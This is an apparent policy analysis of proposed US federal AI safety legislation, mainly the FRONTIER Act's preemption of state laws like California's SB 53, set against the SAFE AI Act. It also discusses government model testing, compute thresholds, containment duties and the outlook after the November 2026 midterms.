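Obernolte and Trahan began with a broader draft in June, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. For example, it would have displaced part of California's watermarking law and asked NIST to develop voluntary standards instead (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

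The July bill is narrower. It bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements.

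The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. The clause refers to "new" obligations, so those states might be able to argue that their existing laws remain in force.

The choice of the three areas is also odd, because they cover duties to disclose, to accept an audit and to report, but not a duty to take care. Read literally, the bill would stop California from making a developer publish its safety plan, but would let California revive SB 1047's duty of care and let New York revive its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk. A court might resist that reading, because a later clause protects state rules for users of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers. Ordinary negligence law would survive on any reading, and California's lawsuit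 against OpenAI most likely would too, because it rests on general laws.

The bill would block state regulation well before the federal system was ready. If it became law on 1 March 2027, its deadlines would fall as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | State rules in the three areas lose their force; developers owe federal reports on new models |
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for a federal incident-reporting system, minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensing rules for evaluators |
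| 1 March 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor |
| One year after the first suitable evaluator gets a licence | Deadline for very large developers to hire an evaluator |

For up to six months, a developer that lost control of a model might not have to report the incident to any government office unless it put lives at imminent risk. For up to a year, nobody could enforce a safety plan against the developer. Rocco adds that the market for evaluators will take years to develop and that the preemption clause has no expiry date.

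Another risk is that the ban on state requirements could remain even if a company persuaded a court to strike down the federal transparency requirements, perhaps as compelled speech. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties. According to the post, one sentence would fix this.

The worst combination would be preemption without any agency able to set standards. Suppose Congress did this by copying SB 53's list of topics into federal law and barring the states from adding to it. Developers' current plans would become the national standard. If researchers then found that the usual biology test missed six percentage points of a model's help to novices, neither federal officials nor California could require the better test. That would take another act of Congress, and in the meantime developers could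 still loosen their own limits. Without preemption, any of the fifty state legislatures could at least try a correction.

Supporters of preemption reasonably reply that developers can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state may end up regulating the whole country. Reporting an incident separately to each state would also waste the time of the people who should be fixing it. This is a good argument for one reporting system and one kind of audit, but a much weaker one for preempting state law where federal law requires nothing.

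The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids fixing today's practices in law, because the under secretary can update the minimums and evaluators can update their methods. The exception is the compute threshold, which the under secretary may raise but not lower, although Kaplan's disclosure shows that leading models can now fall below it. Preemption would apply to every developer, including those below the threshold, so a state couldn't demand a safety report on a model trained with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, even though the federal law wouldn't require one. A leaked Anthropic draft bill would set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, the figure that David Sacks attacked. Congress could avoid choosing between the two numbers now by letting the under secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it.

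An agency with the power to write standards may not use it. An under secretary who disliked regulation could review the minimums every year and leave them weak, while states were barred from setting their own. A better clause would displace a state rule only once a federal standard on the same subject was in force, and would restore the state rule if the agency abandoned that standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for something similar in a text by Rocco, which says that preemption should reach only the function Congress has chosen to take over and that compliance with federal law shouldn't protect a company from state claims.

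The SAFE AI Act would avoid these problems by not preempting stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". The proposal would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, so it is too early to say how strict its minimum requirements would be.

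### Who would test, and what happens if they run late

The senators' plan would have set an outcome duty, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked a model it judged unsafe. If combined with the proof of reasonable steps that senators were also debating, the plan would come close to a compulsory safety case that a reviewer could reject.

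The duty's effect would depend on its wording and on the dangers it lists. A duty to have the right goal is weaker than a duty to take reasonable care, since a company can sincerely pursue a goal and do it badly. Cruz said the work was about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the duty covered only those, it wouldn't apply to AI agents that break into another company's systems.

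Stan reports that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts. One difficulty with government testing is that the testers may not finish on time. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. It also thought that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

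An understaffed agency with no deadline could hold up every model in the country just by being slow, but with a deadline, any model it didn't review in time would be approved by default. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the government 45 days of access before release, but opponents blocked it in the Senate. Forty-five days would be enough for most evaluations by the European code's standard, but too short for a laboratory trial like the one with novices. A compromise would be to allow a limited release at the deadline, for example to customers whose identity the developer has checked, and hold back the full release until the tests are done.

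Preempting state laws would do less harm under a federal duty of care than under a federal list of disclosures, because courts can expect more of developers as practice improves. But if Congress overrode state laws and relied on the duty alone, developers might wait years for a court to tell them what the duty required.

Some members of Congress want more specific language. After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Containment is an obvious gap to fill. Requiring an objective, such as preventing a model in testing from reaching outside systems, would be safer than requiring a particular technique, and the European code's security appendix takes the same approach. The under secretary could supply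 the techniques.

AI companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. An accord can take effect sooner than a statute and does not displace state law, but courts cannot enforce a purely voluntary promise. That is partly why the September letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for binding standards.

### After January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. Sponsors of the current bills will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is the obvious successor and has put forward her own framework.

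The new majority makes hearings and new bills very likely, and broad preemption without strong federal duties much less likely. Democrats still couldn't write the law alone, because they would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto whatever passed. The most likely route is therefore a bargain in which Republicans and the industry get some preemption, and Democrats get minimum standards, outside evaluators and a power to intervene. The FRONTIER Act already offers roughly that bargain and has support from both parties, which gives it a better chance than a bill from one party. The SAFE AI Act also has a Republican sponsor, but it offers the industry less, because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws.

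Further delay in Congress strengthens the states' position. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January, when the new Congress begins. By the time it votes, developers will probably have written plans and filed reports under all three state laws. Members can then review those reports before deciding whether to replace the laws.
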